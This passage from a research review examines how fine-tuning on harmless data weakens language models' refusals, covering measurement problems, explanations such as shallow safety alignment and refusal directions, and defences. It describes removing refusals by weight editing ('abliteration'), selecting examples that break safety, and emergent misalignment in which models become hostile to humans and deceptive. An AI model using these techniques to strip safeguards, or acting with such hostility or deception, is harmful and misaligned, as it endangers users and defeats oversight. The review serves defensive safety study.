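The violation rates need some caution, partly because one of the harmful orders was to increase the oxygen on a life-support machine immediately, which a nurse might have good reason to say. The researchers also checked only 45 responses by hand, though they found the judge's verdicts reasonable. To see whether the safer models were refusing everything, they rewrote all 270 orders as harmless ones. Mostly the models were not, and the average model refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless orders. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused 57.0 per cent of them, yet its violation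 rate on the harmful orders was still above 60 per cent.

### Medical models in conversation

Two smaller comparisons are less favourable to medical training. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in three-turn Japanese conversations designed to get around their refusals, and compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. Medical training lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. The larger model lost more, so the loss was not limited to small models, but it still scored higher than the smaller medical model.

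*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) examines clinical judgement rather than refusals. It compares the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a version fine-tuned on medical text, which did worse on every safety measure. Across 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, the medical version gave biased judgements in 13 pairs and the original in six. With so small a sample, that difference could be due to chance. In another test, which introduced contradictory information, the medical version went wrong in 12 cases that the study's best model got right, and the original went wrong in eight.

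These results come from one model family, which may explain why they look worse than the mixed results from the robot. None of the studies suggests that medical training alone makes a model safer. A model trained on medical text mostly learns how to answer medical questions, and the text contains few examples of when not to answer.

### Models from public repositories

The clinic might instead download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. It would then know even less about what had changed. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited such models using 15 public tests of resistance to harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The table shows how seven public versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 differ from Meta's instruction-trained version. The figures are in points, and a minus sign means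 worse.

| Public model | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
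| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

Six of the seven fine-tuned models became worse at resisting harmful requests, though four of those six dropped by only about three points or less. On cyber misuse, some models improved and others got worse. All seven lost general ability, which may explain some of the improvement on cyber misuse, because a model that writes worse code is less useful to an attacker.

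Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse. But their averages include Meta's pretrained model, which never had the safety training. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points on harmful requests, mostly due to Aegis-SFT-DPO, and 0.6 on cyber misuse. In a second group of models, based on Qwen3-1.7B, average resistance to harmful requests did not fall, and the main problem was that the models refused more harmless requests.

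The sample can't show how common drift is, because the researchers didn't choose it to be representative. They began with about 2,700 public models derived from four small base models, then picked well-documented ones that differed in purpose and method, deliberately including some that their makers had tried to make unsafe. "Abliterated" usually means that a model's refusals have been removed by editing its weights, yet the model of that name lost only 1.9 points. Either the removal largely failed or the tests are not very sensitive. A clinic choosing a downloaded model would therefore need more reassurance than a small average change.

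Guard models are also vulnerable to this kind of damage because they are fine-tuned language models. A clinic might train its guard further on harmless patient messages to reduce false alarms. In the worst case, the guard's refusal rate can fall to zero while the guard still appears to work.

### Safety in languages the clinic did not test

Most safety tests are in English, but a clinic's patients may write in other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English prompts and answers into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time. With repeated runs and different settings, the study covers 357 models. They sent each model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in its fine-tuning language, and measured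 its compliance rate, the share of requests it answered.

Testing a fine-tuned model only in English can miss safety problems in other languages. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Gemma in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English, but after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A clinic that trained this model on messages from Portuguese-speaking patients and tested it in English could conclude that it had become safer.

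The 1-billion-parameter Gemma's rate of compliance with harmful requests often doubled after fine-tuning, whichever training language the team used, with Irish the main exception. Every version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama complied more in English, but only about half complied more in their training language. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen mostly complied less, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become a worse model.

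Changes in general ability did not explain the pattern. As general ability fell in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, compliance with harmful requests rose, but in the smaller Gemma both rose. A clinic therefore could not rely on a general ability test to warn of safety drift.

Hawkins and colleagues used a rather strong training setting, which might exaggerate the changes, although they also found drift with a gentler one. They machine-translated answers in other languages into English for the judge to score, and they argue that a rough translation is enough to show whether a model complied. That is plausible for a plain refusal, but less so for an answer that partly complies or adds a warning to the information.

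### Meaningless answers and unreliable judges

Vishnubhotla and colleagues present the strongest challenge to all of these measurements. After training on multiple-choice questions, their Qwen model answered harmful requests with single letters. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, with four LoRA settings for each, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. They sent every version 1,840 unsafe requests.

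The single-letter answers were part of a wider pattern. The team measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text, and which rises when the text stops making sense. As perplexity rose, the judge, Llama Guard, labelled a larger share of answers harmful because it was misclassifying a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

If the clinic tested its sorter on a standard set of dangerous requests, the sorter would answer each one with a label. The labels would be useless to a criminal, but Llama Guard might still give them a bad score, and the clinic could spend weeks trying to fix a problem that did not exist.

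Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were back near their starting levels. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end of training, so an organisation would normally choose a later version. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful for the base models and for the most accurate fine-tuned version on each task.

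| Training data | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Maths problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Excluding the two Qwen results on multiple-choice questions, which the single-letter answers distort, the larger models barely changed and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen became much safer. Only the smallest Llama got worse on every task. These effects are far milder than those Seth and colleagues found after a single pass through the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also took their headline results after one pass, when they found the effects strongest. Many published figures may therefore describe models at their least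 safe, before an organisation would have finished training them.

Nobody has yet explained the recovery. Longer training can cause other problems, including more memorisation of patient records, so the clinic shouldn't add extra passes just in the hope of restoring refusals.

The choice of test and judge can also reverse a conclusion. After training on maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama looked safer than its base model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the share of answers rated harmful often fell between the first and last passes, while the share that complied with the request rose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same Canadian laboratory, found that safety scores varied surprisingly even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning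 set-up. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also had a substantial effect.

Domain models seem to be especially hard to rank by safety. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models by how often they give unsafe answers, under different combinations of tests and judges. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. The three whose ranks varied most were all domain models. The finance model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places, and the medical model Meditron3 across six. A single test can probably identify a very unsafe model, but it is a poor way to choose between two domain models of middling safety.

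### Native speakers check the judge

If automated judges can be this wrong, the drift they measure might not be real. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested this by asking people to read the answers. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained for three passes over the data and repeated this with three random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 291 harmful requests in each language.

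The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent. In English the researchers detected no change. Korean training data was not the cause, because the Korean rate rose to about 18 per cent even when they trained the model only on English and Chinese. Flagging rates also rose in several languages never in the training data, by 11.7 percentage points in Thai and 8.1 in Vietnamese, although nobody checked the guard's classifications in those languages.

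Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from before and after fine-tuning, without knowing which were which. All three found a rise in unsafe answers, of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the guard's estimate of 14.1 for the same training run. So fine-tuning did make unsafe answers more common, but by less than the guard's estimate. One of the researchers had also read the answers and marked more as unsafe after fine-tuning than before, but the difference was not large enough to count as a detected rise.

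The guard's verdicts on harmless requests help to explain the difference. After fine-tuning, it flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to these requests as well. If that increase came entirely from the guard's reaction to the model's new style, the real rise on harmful requests would be

12.7 − 5.5 = 7.2 points

which is close to what the readers found. The subtraction is only a rough correction, because the harmless requests were written to look dangerous and nobody read the answers to them. Some of those answers may really have been unsafe.

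Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the experiment with IBM's Granite 4.1, which has 3 billion parameters. In Korean, the share of answers the guard flagged as unsafe rose from 19.2 to 40.3 per cent, but only two of four readers detected a rise, and the researchers call the increase likely rather than established. Readers also disagree about what counts as unsafe. The researcher who read Granite's answers marked more than half as unsafe both before and after fine-tuning, while the guard flagged far fewer.

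### What survives the challenge

Changes of a few points in either direction are weak evidence. In the Korean experiment, the rise measured by the guard ranged from 10.3 to 14.1 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. The falls in the maths column of Seth and colleagues' grid are at most 5.6 points, and each comes from a single run, so those models may not have changed at all.

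The falls of 30 to 60 points in refusals are too large to be random variation, but the rise in useful harmful answers may be much smaller. A model trained on code could respond to a dangerous request with irrelevant code, which would count as a failure when only refusals are measured. Someone would have to read the answers to find out. The results for the booking-support models that Choudhari and Singh trained are harder to dismiss. Their strong refusals fell to single digits, and the judge also found that their answers had shifted towards harmful compliance.

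The recovery during longer training does not mean the risk from harmless data can be ignored either. The 1-billion-parameter Llama did not recover, and the rise that the Korean readers confirmed came after three passes, not one. The medical models that did worse as hospital robots were finished, released products. But fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe, as the UltraMedical models and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen show.

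For the clinic, safety drift matters mainly if the model drafts replies. Fine-tuning could make such a model stop refusing unsafe requests without making it worse at medicine, perhaps only in a language that a minority of patients speak. The clinic would have to check that model's own answers in each language its patients use, after the last round of training. A credit model that Seth and colleagues tested lost only 4 points on general refusal tests but failed every test of refusing discriminatory lending requests, so even good general results could mislead the clinic.

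In the Korean experiment, Nikkumbh and colleagues also changed the base model's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had changed them, and detected no rise in harmful answers. This suggests that the rise after fine-tuning on harmless data comes from the particular changes it makes to the weights, not just from their size.

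## Why harmless training data can weaken safety

Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. Their explanations partly overlap but have different implications for a clinic choosing its training data and settings.

### The first few words of an answer

Each token that a model writes depends on the ones before it. For a harmful request x, the probability of a harmful answer h is therefore

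P(h | x) = P(opening of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, opening of h)

Safety training can bring this product close to zero just by making the opening unlikely. Suppose the opening has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and a model that had begun the answer would finish it 60 per cent of the time. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.06 per cent. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the opening to 30 per cent and changes nothing else, that figure becomes 18 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

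Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96.1 per cent of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The two versions differed mainly in the probabilities they assigned to the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

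Part of the reason is that people who write example answers for training do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so the model never sees an example of this. When it later trains on feedback about its own answers, it rarely starts a harmful one, so it gets little correction for what would have followed. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal itself concentrates on early tokens and fades at later ones.

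Fine-tuning on harmless data can displace a model's refusals by teaching it a new way to begin its answers. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 to summarise chats, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones, the rate rose only to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were nearly as good. With training on database queries, the rate was 15.4 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2 per cent under the penalty. This is fairly strong evidence that the explanation holds for Llama 2. The team's other model, Gemma, barely changed under ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, so the penalty had almost no increase to prevent.

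On this account, the style of the clinic's training replies matters more than their subject. If every reply opens with "Thank you for your message", the fine-tuned model may open its reply to a dangerous request the same way and then answer it. The clinic could reduce the risk by starting its replies much as the base model already starts its answers. The account does not obviously explain why maths examples did so little damage in the four models that Seth and colleagues tested, since a worked solution doesn't open like a refusal either. One guess is that those models already began maths answers much as the training examples did.

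How far into an answer safety training reaches also depends on the developer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that when models were trained in stages, average suppression of unsafe text across three models was 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer as with standard training. A 2026 survey, *EvalSafetyGap*, concludes that the evidence fits shallow safety training in selected models but does not show that all models have it. A newer base model may well be less fragile than Llama 2.

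### Refusal directions

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be stronger or weaker depending on the prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of the chat models tested. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

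If all refusals depend on one pattern, a small disturbance to that pattern could change how the model responds to requests unrelated to the training data. This would explain how training on code or contracts could change a model's answers about poisons.

In a later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at 11 sets of requests that a model might decline or fail to answer, including crimes, hate speech, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. Each set had its own direction. Two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or by asking for missing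 information. Removing the safety direction also left 30 to 50 per cent of non-safety refusals in place.

*Minionese* (2026) also cites a finding that models have separate signals for detecting a harmful request and for refusing it. A model can therefore detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

If one part of the model held its safety training, the clinic could try to keep fine-tuning away from that part. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a part exists in five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. If these directions held safety and little else, restricting a later fine-tuning update to these directions, or removing them from the update, should affect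 safety much more than usefulness.

That did not happen. When the team trained the models on maths and kept only the part of the update along these directions, the models learned more maths than they did with the same number of random directions. When the team did the same with harmful answers, the models became more harmful. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions. When the team trained on a mixture of 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful answers and removed the directions from the update, harmfulness and maths ability fell together. The update from harmful training also overlapped more with the update from maths than with the reverse of the original safety training.

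Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in the activations, where harmful and harmless prompts shared most of the same strong patterns. This is compatible with the single-direction result, because one pattern among thousands can determine whether a model refuses even if the model otherwise processes both kinds of prompt in much the same way. The team tested only linear separations, so a more complicated boundary might exist. For now, the clinic should not expect that freezing a few well-chosen weights will protect safety without making the model worse at its job. It should also expect a general increase in refusals to include more refusals of ordinary questions about doses.

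### The curvature of the training path

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data eventually changes a model's weights along directions that matter for safety, though the update may largely miss those directions at first. If only a few directions matter, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. With 100 sensitive directions among 8 billion weights, a random update would put about one part in 80 million of its squared length into them.

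Their argument needs a measure of sensitivity. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x. The gradient ∇ log p(y | x) lists how much the logarithm of that probability changes with a tiny change in each weight. The Fisher information matrix averages the products of these changes over safety-related prompts and the model's own answers:

F = E[∇ log p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x)ᵀ]

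If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss of safe behaviour L, meaning how far the model's answers to those prompts have moved from the base model's, is approximately

L ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue gives how steeply L rises along it. The sensitive subspace consists of all linear combinations of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

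Springer and colleagues then set three conditions. First, sensitivity must be concentrated in these d directions: each must have an eigenvalue of at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues must sum to almost zero. Second, fine-tuning must at first move the weights almost entirely in directions outside the sensitive subspace. Third, as the weights move, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn their movement towards the sensitive subspace, with an acceleration of at least γ.

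The growth of the loss follows from these conditions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its matrix of second derivatives, both measured at the base model. Training moves the weights against the gradient, and after a short amount of training t the total change is

Δ(t) = −t g + ½ t² H g + smaller terms

Only the part of this change inside the sensitive subspace matters for safety. By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing there. By the third, Hg contributes at least γ. The drift into the subspace, s, is therefore at least about

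s(t) ≈ ½ γ t²

This is the same formula as for the distance an object falls under constant acceleration. Because every direction in the subspace has an eigenvalue of at least λ, a drift of s costs at least ½ λ s². Substituting the drift gives

L ≥ ½ λ (½ γ t²)² = ⅛ λ γ² t⁴

Doubling the training makes the drift 2² = 4 times as large and the loss 4² = 16 times as large. A loss of 0.01 after 50 training steps would become 0.16 after 100. If the update overlapped the sensitive subspace from the start, drift would grow in proportion to t and loss in proportion to t², so doubling the training would only quadruple the loss.

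The proof assumes that the base model matches its safety goals perfectly (although the researchers say a weaker condition is enough), that the loss is smooth, and that training follows the gradient continuously. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of data. The result also holds only early in training, and the theorem doesn't specify how many steps that is. Even within that period, the first push may overlap slightly with the sensitive subspace, by an amount ε. This overlap adds up to εt to the drift, so the t² term is larger only once t exceeds about 2ε/γ. A law of steady growth also can't describe the later recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in their larger models.

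The main experiments test parts of the theory, but not the fourth-power law. Sensitivity was indeed concentrated in a few directions in the models tested. With full fine-tuning, a score for how far an update reached into the sensitive subspace mostly separated the damaging datasets from the safer ones, but it did not do so reliably with LoRA, the method the clinic would probably use. The researchers did not measure the acceleration γ directly because doing so requires too much computation for models of this size.

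They also describe the loss of safety as inevitable under their conditions, but it did not happen in some of their own results. A judge rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either chat summaries or 100 maths problems. Training on the same maths problems raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.63. Either the conditions do not hold for every model and dataset, or the acceleration is sometimes too small to matter.

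The practical advice is still sensible. In this theory, t is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, so the clinic can reduce t by lowering either. A good safety result after the first few steps is weak evidence that the model will still be safe a hundred steps later. A method that steers the update away from the sensitive directions only at the start of training may also stop working later.

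### Examples that push towards harm

Some harmless examples weaken safety far more than others. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied this in models that answer spoken questions. In these models, an encoder that stays fixed during fine-tuning turns sound into numbers, which the language model takes as input. The team measured how close each harmless clip was to harmful recordings, then fine-tuned the models on either the closest quarter of the clips or a random quarter.

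Training Kimi-Audio on a random quarter of the clips raised its share of harmful answers from 4.6 to 5.4 per cent, while training on the closest quarter raised it to 58.1 per cent. The researchers think that training a model to answer requests close to those it refuses shifts the boundary of what it refuses. The kind of closeness that mattered varied by model. For Kimi-Audio it was the meaning of the words, and choosing clips by meaning raised the share to 87.1 per cent. For Qwen2.5-Omni, similarity of sound, such as the speaker's voice, weakened safety more than similarity of meaning. A third model showed little difference between close and random clips. Results from random samples were erratic, as Kimi-Audio's share of harmful answers was 2.9 per cent after training on half the clips and 32.7 per cent after training on three-quarters.

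Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked at the weights instead. They found the direction in which a model's weights move when it trains on unsafe answers, and the direction in which they move during safety training. As three models trained on harmless instructions, their weights moved steadily further along the unsafe direction and hardly at all along the safe one. The team then scored each training example by the update u that it would cause:

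risk = (u · unsafe direction) − (u · safe direction)

Here u and the directions have length one, and the score is the sum of the results from the different parts of the model. The team sorted a public set of harmless instructions by this score and fine-tuned a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

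| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

None of these examples was harmful in itself, so a filter for offensive or dangerous content would have passed them. Similarity alone predicted the damage less reliably. With Qwen3, one earlier method that compares examples by their activations gave 84.2 per cent for its riskiest group and 1.1 per cent for its safest, but with Llama 2 it did not separate the two groups.

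The training paths also provide a rough check on the curvature theory. In Qwen3, safety fell slowly and then collapsed, as a fourth-power law might suggest. But the model moved fastest along the unsafe direction at the start and slowed later, whereas the theory predicts that drift speeds up. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory, because the unsafe direction is not the same as the sensitive subspace, but it means the sudden collapse is not good evidence for the theory either.

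For the clinic, these results favour checking individual examples over judging the dataset by its subject. The examples that score as risky might be ones it needs, such as sound replies about overdoses, so deleting them could make the model less useful. Trying to reduce over-refusal might also weaken safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can lead it to answer harmful ones too.

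### Recognising harm without refusing

Choosing low-risk examples may not be enough. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two earlier scoring methods to pick the 100 harmless examples least likely to conflict with safety. After full fine-tuning on them, Llama 3.1 still gave unsafe answers to between 53 and 71 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the method and on how much extra safety training the model had received. Two things may explain why these figures are higher than those in the table above. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that their versions of the same two methods ranked examples poorly, and they used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning for their main tests. Guo and colleagues' own comparison shows how much the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning matters. The table below gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training on harmless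 instructions.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

LoRA prevented the damage from 100 examples, but Llama had lost much of that protection by 5,000. The full fine-tuning here was unusually destructive. Llama's score on a four-option general knowledge test fell from 68.6 per cent to 55.0 after 100 examples and 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A careful organisation would have noticed the drop and used gentler settings.

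Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to a fault in routing, their term for the last stage of processing, where a model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew more. Copying the final layer's activations from the safer version into the fine-tuned one at the start of an answer restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. Starting each answer with an apology also cut unsafe answers sharply, from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one version. This fits the idea that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer, and it suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the model's ability to recognise harm.

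Roh and colleagues found the same split in their audio models, which still detected harmful content after they stopped refusing it. They thought fine-tuning overwrote both detection and refusal in text models, but Guo and colleagues' results for Llama suggest otherwise.

The routing study by Guo and colleagues only partly agrees with the curvature theory of Springer and colleagues. Both hold that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, but Springer and colleagues place the sharp curvature in the base model from the start. In the routing study, extra safety training had made the model about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, and high sensitivity returned only during fine-tuning, mainly in the last layers. If Guo and colleagues are right, the clinic could not predict where the damage will occur by measuring the base model before fine-tuning.

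For a clinic with a few thousand examples, LoRA is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay safe. If the routing account is right, the damage should be fairly easy to repair, because the model still has most of what it needs to refuse harmful requests.

### Emergent misalignment

Everything so far concerns models that stop refusing after training on sound examples. Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which a model trained on flawed or harmful examples in one narrow field starts to behave badly in many others without anyone asking it to. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, makes sense, and falls outside the field of the training data, so reckless investment advice from a model trained on such advice would not count.

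In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), the models trained only on programming tasks but went on to express hostility to humans, give malicious advice about everyday life and act deceptively. Roh and colleagues cite rates of up to 50 per cent for this kind of behaviour.

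Gulati and Raval found a similar effect with images. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racist remarks, then asked it about unrelated pictures and general topics. Another model rated the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The score rose from about 1 to 71 on unrelated pictures and reached 41 on text questions. With a LoRA rank of 8 instead of 128, the score was 39 on pictures but only 1 on text. A clinic that tests its model for reading rash photos only on text could therefore miss the misalignment.

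The paper also reports a score of 39 when only 10 per cent of the training data was harmful. That score and its margin of error are identical to those for the rank-8 model, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake. The score is therefore weak evidence that a small share of harmful data is enough to weaken safety.

This is particularly relevant to makers of domain models, because training on flawed professional advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 questions from outside those fields. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent after training on medical advice, 34.5 per cent after financial advice and 27.3 per cent after sports advice. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026),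 training on bad medical advice also led to harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

Flawed advice can weaken refusals as well. Springer and colleagues classify bad medical advice as "seemingly benign", but after LoRA training on it, their Qwen model scored 3.92 out of 5 for harmfulness, not far below its 4.55 after training on openly harmful examples. A content filter would probably pass a calm, polite reply that recommends the wrong dose. The clinic's old replies could easily include such errors, along with advice that has become outdated. But these experiments mostly used training sets consisting largely of bad advice, so they don't show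 that a few mistakes among thousands of sound replies would have the same effect.

Studies also disagree on how much small models are at risk. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and Gulati and Raval produced it in a model with 4 billion parameters. The training data may explain some of the disagreement. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, for instance, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions built for programming.

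It is still unclear why the effects of such narrow training spread so far, but the kind of data seems to affect the kind of harm. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them give directly harmful recommendations, which is the greater worry for a clinic.

Adding good examples may not solve the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work in which diluting the bad data, or training on harmless data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data. For the clinic, those prompts would be patients' messages. The clinic would do better to have a nurse or physician remove bad advice before training than to rely on good replies to outweigh it.

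## Keeping or restoring safety behaviour

A developer can protect a model's safety behaviour before, during or after fine-tuning, or while the model is in use. Methods applied earlier need more access. For example, choosing training examples requires the training data, but a developer can place a guard model around any model. The clinic needs these methods only if its model also drafts replies.

### Choosing the training examples

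Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, choose examples under a limit on side effects. The developer supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a small set that shows the target skill, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's answers should not change. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target skill. Let F be the Fisher matrix for the reference prompts, which measures how sensitive the answers are to each change in the weights. The method looks for the weight change Δ that makes

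−gᵀΔ as large as possible, while ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

The first expression is the expected gain in the skill, ρ is the maximum drift allowed, and ε limits the size of the change. The program then picks the examples whose combined effect comes closest to that change, and the developer fine-tunes on them in the usual way.

In the medical test, the team used their method to select a quarter of a pool of 2,000 exam questions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on them. Accuracy on a different medical exam rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 points for four other selection methods, one of them random. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 3.8 points instead of 6.2 to 8.3. The clinic would give up some of an already small accuracy gain to limit the larger drop in truthfulness.

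The trade-off was this poor because 77 per cent of the candidate examples improved medical answers partly through weight changes that also affected the reference answers. In a test on emotional-support conversations, 8 per cent of the examples did this, and the reference scores improved along with the emotional-support skill. The medical test measured truthfulness and social bias, not refusals. A clinic using the method to protect refusals would have to include dangerous requests in the reference set.

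### Mixing in safety examples

The clinic can also add examples of safe behaviour to its training data. It first collects dangerous requests that patients might send and harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about the highest safe dose of paracetamol for a toddler. The base model answers all of them, and a nurse or physician corrects or discards the bad answers. Using the base model's own wording helps preserve how it begins refusals.

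The clinic then shuffles these examples into its ordinary replies, perhaps 1,000 among 9,000 (illustrative figures), so that most training batches contain both. If m is the share of safety examples, training reduces

L = (1 − m) L_task + m L_safety

An update that makes refusals less likely raises the second term of the loss, so later training steps counteract it. The final test has to use requests that were not in the training data, because the model may have learned to refuse only the ones it saw.

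Using reference examples to select training data can work better than mixing them into it. In a coding test by Jung and colleagues, their selection method improved coding more and caused less drift than any of the mixtures with 10 or 20 per cent reference examples, without training on those examples. The examples concerned stereotypes, however, so the result provides little evidence about refusals.

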